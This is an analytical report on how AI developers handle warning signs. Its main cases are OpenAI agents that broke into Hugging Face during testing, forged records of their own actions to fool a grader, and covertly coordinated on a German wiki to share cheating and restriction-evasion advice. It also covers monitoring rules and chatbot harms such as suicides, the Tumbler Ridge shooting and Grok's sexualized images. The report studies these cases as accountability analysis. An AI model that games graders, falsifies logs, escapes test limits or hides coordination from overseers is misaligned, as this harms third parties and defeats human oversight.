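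METR disagreed with OpenAI's July explanation of the motive. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Many therefore looked for ways to fake the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful forgeries.

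A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by removing the answers or dropping impossible tasks. Those fixes may not stop an agent that studies its grader and is willing to attack a third party to learn more, because it could do this on any task with a grader it doesn't fully understand.

In August, OpenAI moved partway toward METR's view. It still listed the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but it added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer, because of what they believed about the grader. OpenAI said the outside inquiry had informed its analysis. The inquiry probably contributed to this change in the company's explanation, though OpenAI's own researchers were studying the same transcripts.

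METR also received more evidence because it checked how complete the first set was. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators took a random sample of messages, found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back to work with a collection that METR thinks covers a bit over 90%.

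The inquiry still had serious limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. OpenAI also restricted the inquiry to the period from June 26 through July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response.

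### Whether OpenAI's diagnosis is too narrow

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", something that better security and better training tasks will fix. He also complains that the technical report contains almost none of the models' actual reasoning, and none from the employees who saw the message board and let the work continue. The complaint about the models is a little unfair, since OpenAI quoted them at some length in its shorter account. The complaint about the employees is more serious, because outsiders can read what an agent wrote before it joined the attack but not why the on-call staff thought on June 27 that the test could go on.

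Others object to the terms of the outside inquiry. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who wants dozens of investigators from organizations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. His comparison exaggerates the loss of transcripts, since METR eventually received nearly all of them, but it is fair about the timing. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

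OpenAI's explanation of the immediate causes is convincing. Its description of the attack as an "outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of events is harder to accept, because the behavior that led to the exceptional damage at Hugging Face was not itself unusual. By OpenAI's own timeline, agents first tried to get around their restrictions in May on ordinary tasks, including one that involved a spreadsheet. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

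METR had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days after its report appeared, researchers with no access to OpenAI used public web pages to answer part of that question.

### The German wiki

In late August, a group searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents found that agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board, where they shared answers and advice on cheating and on evading restrictions. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher. Anyone can edit DseWiki, which is 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

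Published counts of the agents' activity differ slightly. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 edits, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the agents as working on some kind of web research test with controlled access to the web. This bears directly on OpenAI's diagnosis of the July attack, because people can explain away a break-in during a hacking test by saying that OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but nobody had asked these agents to attack anything.

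The researchers reconstructed the dates from the wiki's records. According to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*, agents first wrote to the site on May 24 and began coordinating in large numbers on June 16. On June 19, while a moderator was deleting their pages, one agent directed the others to a backup. Visitors associated with OpenAI came to the site on June 21. The posts largely stopped the next day, with some activity on July 1 and 2.

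No single clue proved that the agents were OpenAI's. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. About half of the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, but an agent can use any name. The visits and the sudden silence that followed are better evidence, because they would be an odd coincidence if OpenAI had nothing to do with the posts. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

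It is less clear who at OpenAI knew, and when. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared on September 4 and kept it quiet while dealing with Hugging Face. The visits suggest that someone at the company knew in June. Both could be true if the employees who dealt with the wiki didn't tell senior staff, which would resemble what happened to the warning in late May.

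Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at such incidents, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI gave several reasons for not disclosing the wiki incident. Before the story appeared, a spokesperson said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. This explains why the report left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI didn't disclose it separately. Afterwards, OpenAI said that it considered the wiki incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events.

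The second reason is better, since one more example doesn't tell the public much if a developer has already announced that its agents misuse shared services. But OpenAI had just described the July attack as the product of rare circumstances, and the wiki was evidence against that. It showed that agents behaved similarly on a different kind of task, where nobody had told them to look for security flaws.

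OpenAI had an earlier chance to mention the wiki. According to Nolan, two members of Congress asked the company after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Satter reported in a follow-up that OpenAI did not immediately reply when asked why it had waited.

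Once volunteers knew what to look for, they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small, many were unconfirmed, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company. Outsiders can read what an agent wrote, but usually only the developer can tell whether the agent was its own.

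### A reporting framework and the Medicare breach

After the Reuters story, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment that it finds in training, testing and use. It published the framework on September 16, with deadlines for disclosure and a first set of six cases. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The controls introduced after July may have worked, or OpenAI may not yet have found or published the more recent cases.

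A similar delay followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI didn't report it to the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Three months is a long delay because the owner of a health data system can't check what the agent saw or close the gap until it knows about the breach.

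Deadlines should shorten such delays when OpenAI knows it has an incident. They would have helped much less in late May, when employees saw the message board but did not treat it as an incident. The framework is also voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events.

### What OpenAI changed, and why

The five dates for the two best-documented cases are as follows:

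| Case | First signal | Awareness | First mitigation | Change of process | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Late May, seen by an internal team | July 19; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | Repair of the service on July 5–6; tests stopped from July 19 | Announced by August 26 | July 21 |
| German wiki | Agents' posts from May 24 | Possibly June 21; senior officials weeks before September 4 | Possibly June 22 | Reporting framework, September 16 | After Reuters' story of September 4 |

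OpenAI responded to the July attack at all four levels, but did the least to change its published estimate of risk. It first blocked ExploitGym, removed the internal service from the research environment, and rebuilt the compromised systems. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security. In late August some work was slowly resuming, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

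The new tests included one that measures whether a model will compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and alignment evaluations for models that OpenAI uses only internally. The internal evaluations are the more important change, because the model behind the attack was never meant for release, so a check before launch would not have caught it.

OpenAI also changed its rules on monitoring. Automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the more capable Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behavior, so the result doesn't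 show how well the monitor would catch other kinds. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehavior than its predecessor's, which makes the new requirement less useful for the class of models it covers most broadly.

The 30-minute rule more directly addresses the failure of June 27, when staff received an alert, understood a good deal of it and let the test run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas previously someone had to find a reason to stop. The rule is sensible when a pause does little harm compared with an attack. If an attack would do a hundred times as much harm as a pause that prevents it, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%.

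The rule would also have made a difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. From about 14:43, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, and then gained administrator control of a research cluster. A pause by 12:33 would probably have prevented both. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so it works only if a person or program rates the alert correctly.

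It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done without an outside victim, but its response in early July allows a rough comparison. By July 5, agents had taken control of an internal service, but no outside company had reported a break-in. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. After July 20, it shut down a family of models and paused training. The July 19 compromise of OpenAI's systems was worse than the earlier one, which explains some of the difference, but the harm to Hugging Face probably explains a good part of the rest. OpenAI attributes the new safeguards partly to the incident and partly to Astra's capabilities.

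The causes of the reporting framework are easier to identify. OpenAI had known about the wiki for at least several weeks without publishing anything, then promised the framework within days of the Reuters story. It therefore changed its disclosure rule because of the outside researchers and the press, having already changed its monitoring and training in response to its own alert and Hugging Face's evidence.

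The pause in training is among the best evidence that OpenAI's beliefs changed, because it was expensive and delayed the company's research. The pause was too short to prevent a limited release of Astra on September 3, about six weeks after the first disclosure. OpenAI later canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, which is also consistent with a stricter attitude.

OpenAI changed how it publicly described the risk. In July it mainly presented the attack as evidence of what its models could do in cybersecurity. In August it called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that the capabilities of today's models made loss-of-control incidents possible. It gave its reasons but published no probability from before or after the attack, so outsiders can tell which way its estimate moved, but not by how much.

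## Deaths, lawsuits and regulators

OpenAI chose which records of the Hugging Face break-in to publish, and it left out what its employees wrote while they let the tests continue. US courts can demand such records and make employees answer questions under oath, and a state attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing anyone. The records are especially useful for dating a belief, because an old email shows what its author thought before anyone knew the outcome.

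So far, though, the public has mostly seen legal complaints, which present only the plaintiffs' side. Their lawyers choose the worst exchanges from thousands, and the company disputes the complaints. Families sue over deaths, not over conversations that went well, so lawsuits are almost useless for estimating how often a chatbot does harm. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so if those users were typical, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A user's death is therefore weak evidence against the product, but the conversations can be much stronger evidence if they contain replies that a working safeguard would have prevented.

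### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family alleges that nobody intervened and that the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI's software was flagging messages four months before Adam died, but perhaps no one at the company knew until much later.

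In its court response that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. A legal defense is poor evidence of what a company believes, because it is written to win the case. OpenAI's public statements are more informative. On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* also reports. This acknowledgment and the claim about urging Adam to seek help can both be true, since a model may repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous replies in between. A test with a single question and answer would miss those replies.

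OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025. A parent can link an account to a teenager's and change its settings, but can't read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, the parent may get an alert by email, text message or push notification, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI later added age-estimation software and rules for how its models should treat minors. In August 2026, it combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). This version reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours (NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026)).

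It is unclear how well all this works. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively, found failures in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

More families have sued since. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026), and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A suit may concern conversations with a much older model, so OpenAI can't conclude from the growing number of suits that its current protections have failed, or from a month with few suits that they are working.

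### OpenAI's estimates of distress

Measuring the problem gave OpenAI a better way to learn how common it was. On October 27, 2025, two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which included the estimates below. The last column gives the share of GPT-5's answers that were acceptable before and after an update that month, in tests that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult.

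| Sign in the conversation | Users per week | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages | Acceptable answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 50% → 97% |

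OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and how the model should respond, and checked them with outside mental health experts. It then used the guides to estimate rates in production traffic. More than 170 clinicians helped. When several of them judged the same answer, they agreed only 71–77% of the time, so no grader could have matched them all.

The company warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved. The behavior is so rare that even small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If a grader wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the estimate for suicidal planning.

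The 1.2 million is an estimate of how many users showed signs of a crisis, whatever the cause and however well the model responded. It isn't a count of people ChatGPT harmed, though it is sometimes read as one. Multiplying it by the 9% of answers that were unacceptable after the update wouldn't give that count either, because the 9% comes from unusually hard cases. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after, which is the most important number for judging the risk.

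The 27% is still uncomfortable because OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August with claims of better behavior in mental health emergencies, and two months later a new test showed that it usually failed in the hardest conversations about delusions. The rise to 92% may overstate the improvement, since OpenAI wrote the guides and used them both to improve the model and to grade it.

The measurement led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It reported results for both in the GPT-5.1 system card in November, but it did not publish a score that would block a launch, so outsiders can't confirm whether it also adopted a new launch rule. The lawsuit probably wasn't the only cause. OpenAI had been working on these problems since the spring, and in September the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six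 other companies to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children.

### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI lets people talk with invented or imitated characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on October 22, 2024. The same day, Character.AI announced changes to its models for minors, a notice after an hour of use, and a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline when they write about self-harm. The company can't have designed these measures in response to a complaint filed that day, but it may well have known a suit was coming.

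For the next year, Character.AI tried to make the conversations safer. It gave minors a separate model in December 2024, after two more families sued. In March 2025 it began offering parents reports on their children's use. In May a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case and wouldn't accept, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. More families sued in September.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company had treated bad replies as the problem in its earlier fixes, but it now conceded, at least publicly, that open-ended chat itself might be the problem.

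The company gave up less with the restriction than it might seem, because minors made up under a tenth of its users and legislators were already considering bans. Character.AI may have decided that teenagers were a legal liability without changing its mind about whether chat was bad for them. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Garcia may have got what she wanted, but without a trial the public probably won't see the internal documents that could show whether the company changed its mind.

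### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that OpenAI's software had flagged her conversations several times in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered telling the police, but the company decided against it.

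What happened during that review is disputed. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* relays a Wall Street Journal report that several employees had urged senior leaders to alert the police, and that some read the shooter's scenarios of gun violence as a sign of real intent. British Columbia alleges in its own suit that the review team recommended a referral and that leadership refused (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold required. These accounts are compatible, because staff may have been alarmed by a case that did not meet the written rule, just as GPT-4o's testers were uneasy about a model that had passed its tests.

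OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it will contact the police. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today".

OpenAI's admission is unusually specific for a company, because it names a decision that the old rule produced and the new one would reverse. The rule changed because OpenAI's view of the evidence changed. Under the old rule, it treated the absence of a stated plan as fairly reassuring, but it now thinks that someone on the verge of violence may not mention one.

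If O'Leary's dates are right, the shooting can't have caused that change. She says the work on the criteria took place "several months" before her letter, and the attack happened only 16 days before it. OpenAI had therefore probably loosened its rule while the attacker was still alive, but evidently had not used the new rule to review this old case. A developer that revises a threshold has a list of the decisions it made under the previous one. Reviewing the closest calls would take little work compared with monitoring hundreds of millions of users, and in this case it might have led to a referral before February.

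The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police had released her name, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. The company promised to improve that system and to review its detection thresholds periodically. It also agreed, at ministers' request, to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. The Logic, in a report linked from its *OpenAI commits stronger safety protocols*, said the federal government was threatening legislation unless OpenAI made changes, so outside pressure influenced these later promises more than it did the new criteria.

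A looser rule for reporting users to the police leads a company to report more innocent people. In an invented example, reviewers look at 10,000 accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule refers 100 accounts, including two of the ten, while a looser one refers 800, including five. The looser rule identifies three more attackers but also reports almost 700 more people who would have harmed nobody. OpenAI could have accepted that tradeoff because it had come to think violence was more likely, or because it had become more willing to report innocent people.

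On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier total for comparison and no count of arrests or charges. The company did link to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI alerted the FBI. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

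OpenAI announced new limits on its models in the same post. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence. The company also promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. If the reports include referral counts, outsiders will be able to see whether referrals rise or fall.

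The victims and the province are trying to get OpenAI's records. British Columbia asked the company for the attacker's chat history, and the province's attorney general says it refused. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the premier blamed 30 new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the California courts to dismiss dozens of claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. But the decision not to call the police was made in the United States, and the records of that decision would show what OpenAI's leaders believed in June 2025.

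### Grok's sexualized images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests in public on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to edit photographs of real women to make the women appear undressed or nearly undressed, and it often complied. Some of the pictures were of children. Owen and Hayes put the total number of pictures in the millions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of Grok's posts and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Because Grok posted the images publicly, outsiders could measure the rate of harm almost as well as xAI could.

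xAI had reason to expect this. Journalists had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, and in August that its video tool had made topless clips of a celebrity. Early in January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That treated the problem as misuse by individuals.

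On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying customers. This reduced the number of images but did not make the remaining ones acceptable. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok that weekend, Britain's media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14. Later that day, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying customers. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot over the next two weeks found that it still often produced sexualized images of people, even after the reporters said the subjects did not consent.

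xAI already had the evidence, and what changed in those two weeks was the cost of ignoring it. The company published no new estimate of risk and no account of why earlier warnings had failed to produce a block. Of the four cases, this is the clearest one of new conduct with no sign of a new belief.

| Case | First signal | Awareness | First mitigation | Change of rule or process | Public disclosure |
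|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Automated flags from December 2024 (alleged) | By August 26, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | New standard tests, October 27, 2025 | August 26, 2025, in the suit |
| Character.AI | By February 2024 | By October 22, 2024 | Announced October 22, 2024 | Announced October 29, 2025; due by November 25 | October 22, 2024, in the suit |
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025 (ban) | Several months before February 26, 2026 | February 2026, in the press |
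| Grok | Press reports from May 2025; surge in late December | By early January 2026 | January 9, 2026 | January 14, 2026 | Immediate, since the images were public |

### What developers now have to report

In each of these cases, the public first learned of the harm from a source other than the developer. Two sets of rules now require reports to governments, though they were written to address other dangers.

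The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code sets the deadlines of two to fifteen days described earlier. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes.

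California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
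- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in OpenAI's framework, 50 deaths or $1 billion, except that serious injuries also count toward the 50. The reports are confidential, but the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. Breaking the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

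Neither set of rules fits the four cases well. A teenager's suicide after months of chatting isn't a catastrophe as California defines it, and the developer hasn't lost control of the model in any usual sense. The suicide could count as a death under the European code, but only if the developer accepts that its model was involved, which OpenAI disputes in court. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are far below California's threshold of 50. The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over doesn't fit any of the European categories cleanly, because the takeover caused no security breach or measurable harm. The Next Web says this partly supports OpenAI's complaint that it had no clear standard to follow.

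Another California law comes closer by requiring operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will count the times a safeguard worked, so information about failures will still have to come from elsewhere.

Both sets of rules also depend on what the developer notices. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff first judge whether an event is a safety incident and, if so, whether the law requires a report. A company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report than a careful one because it notices fewer.

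### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about how tightly it controlled its tests, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

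The most informative allegation is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told Bonta's office there had been more than 80 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). If both figures use the same definition, anyone who estimated the frequency of such incidents from OpenAI's published cases would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. It took a state investigation to find this out. The undisclosed incidents may be minor, or OpenAI may still be investigating them.

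The complaint also conflicts with what OpenAI has published. Bonta's office writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its own security alert on July 19 had led it to the tests. Either the lawyers condensed OpenAI's account or OpenAI has given two different ones. When OpenAI found out is the fact that internal messages could best establish, and it affects how much credit the company's monitoring deserves.

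The public may wait a long time for those messages. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued 47 days later, saying it had received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint is therefore based largely on what outsiders already knew. According to The Next Web, fifteen states had earlier demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the attack, which makes it more likely that the records will still exist.

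The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, they could be enormous. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either penalty, because a court could enforce it without determining what the company believes.

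### Does liability encourage silence?

US law protects companies more when they fix a product than when they admit what was wrong with it. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use safety measures a company took after an accident to prove that it was negligent. California has a similar rule, though it doesn't apply to strict liability for defective products. Many courts don't extend this protection to a company's own investigation of what went wrong. A developer that quietly adds parental controls is therefore fairly safe, but if it writes "we now think this risk was ten times what we told you", a plaintiff can use that as evidence.

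A company that follows this incentive will fix the product, add a test, perhaps change a rule, and avoid publishing a revised estimate. Developers did roughly this in these cases. The lack of new estimates is only weak evidence that nobody inside changed their mind, because a company that had changed its mind completely would have the same legal reason not to publish one.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Juries punish a company more heavily if it knew about a danger and carried on, and the 377 flags are damaging to OpenAI because its own software recorded them. A company without such software would have had a simpler defense. Reuters reported that legal advisers had resisted a closer look at incidents like the wiki. OpenAI denies this, but if true, it would fit the pattern.

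But lawyers' caution evidently doesn't always prevent disclosure, particularly when a minister is waiting for an answer. OpenAI published its mental health estimates while the Raines were suing it, and O'Leary conceded, when further lawsuits were almost certain, that the company would now refer an account it had declined to refer. Both disclosures had some legal value because they helped the company look careful and responsive, but they also gave its opponents material that no court had yet forced it to produce.

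Aviation reduces the conflict through confidential reporting. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar arrangement for AI would suit near misses such as the wiki much better than deaths, because the families have a strong claim to know what the developer knew.

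## Why outside signals are discounted

Discounting a warning means letting it change an estimate less than it would at face value. Developers have to do this constantly, because many warnings are mistaken or trivial. But OpenAI gave little weight to its testers' unease about GPT-4o and to early signs that its agents were passing notes to one another, and both warnings turned out to be right. There are at least seven possible explanations for such mistakes, and the remedy depends on which is correct. If a company gives evidence the wrong weight, it needs a better rule for making decisions, but that rule won't help if the evidence never reaches the people who decide.

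### Numbers against judgment

A colleague who is uneasy about a system has to prove the doubt, and tends to lose the argument to someone with a test score, because anyone can compare a score with last month's and there is no similar way to compare unease.

The space shuttle Challenger is the classic example of a discounted warning. It broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber O-ring seals failed in a booster rocket. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that it wasn't safe to fly.

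The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the existing data were more informative than they had seemed. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would have been about one in 300. It was reasonable for the managers to want numbers, but they had compared only the flights with damage, some of which took place in warm weather, and left out the flights without damage.

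AI developers have less excuse for discounting outside signals than NASA, which had only 24 flights to learn from. A tester who feels that a model is slightly off can often check that impression within days by counting, for example, how many replies praise a bad idea.

OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts fits this explanation well, since the company had no rule for weighing those doubts against good scores. But numbers don't always determine whether a model launches. Bad numbers stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after predicting more severe unauthorized actions. Bad numbers apparently don't stop launches reliably unless the company has also set a limit on how bad they can be.

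### The wrong category

Companies sort warnings so that the right team can handle them. The category then determines who sees a warning and which repair looks sufficient.

Older industries have had time to agree on how to classify events. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that people in aviation agree on what counts as a near miss, such as two aircraft nearly colliding. AI developers agree less on what counts as a near miss by an AI agent.

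OpenAI's response of July 5, 2026, supports this explanation. Staff treated the agents' takeover of an internal service as a software security problem, so they made a security fix and did not address the cause. The wiki incident is weaker evidence. OpenAI said it resembled misalignment the company had already disclosed, but gave that reason only after reporters had exposed the incident, so it may have been justifying its handling of the incident after the fact.

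### Warnings that don't reach the top

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* attributes the decision partly to knowledge being scattered among separate parts of NASA that tended toward secrecy, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. A warning can disappear in such an organization without anyone suppressing it. If three managers in a row each pass on a doubtful warning 60% of the time (an invented figure), it will reach the top only 22% of the time.

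This fits what happened at OpenAI in early July, when the leaders handling the compromised service didn't know what another team had seen in May, but it doesn't fit another warning about the same tests. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried in Business Standard, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

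That warning reached people with authority, but it is less clear whether they were the right people. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

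### Schedules and revenue

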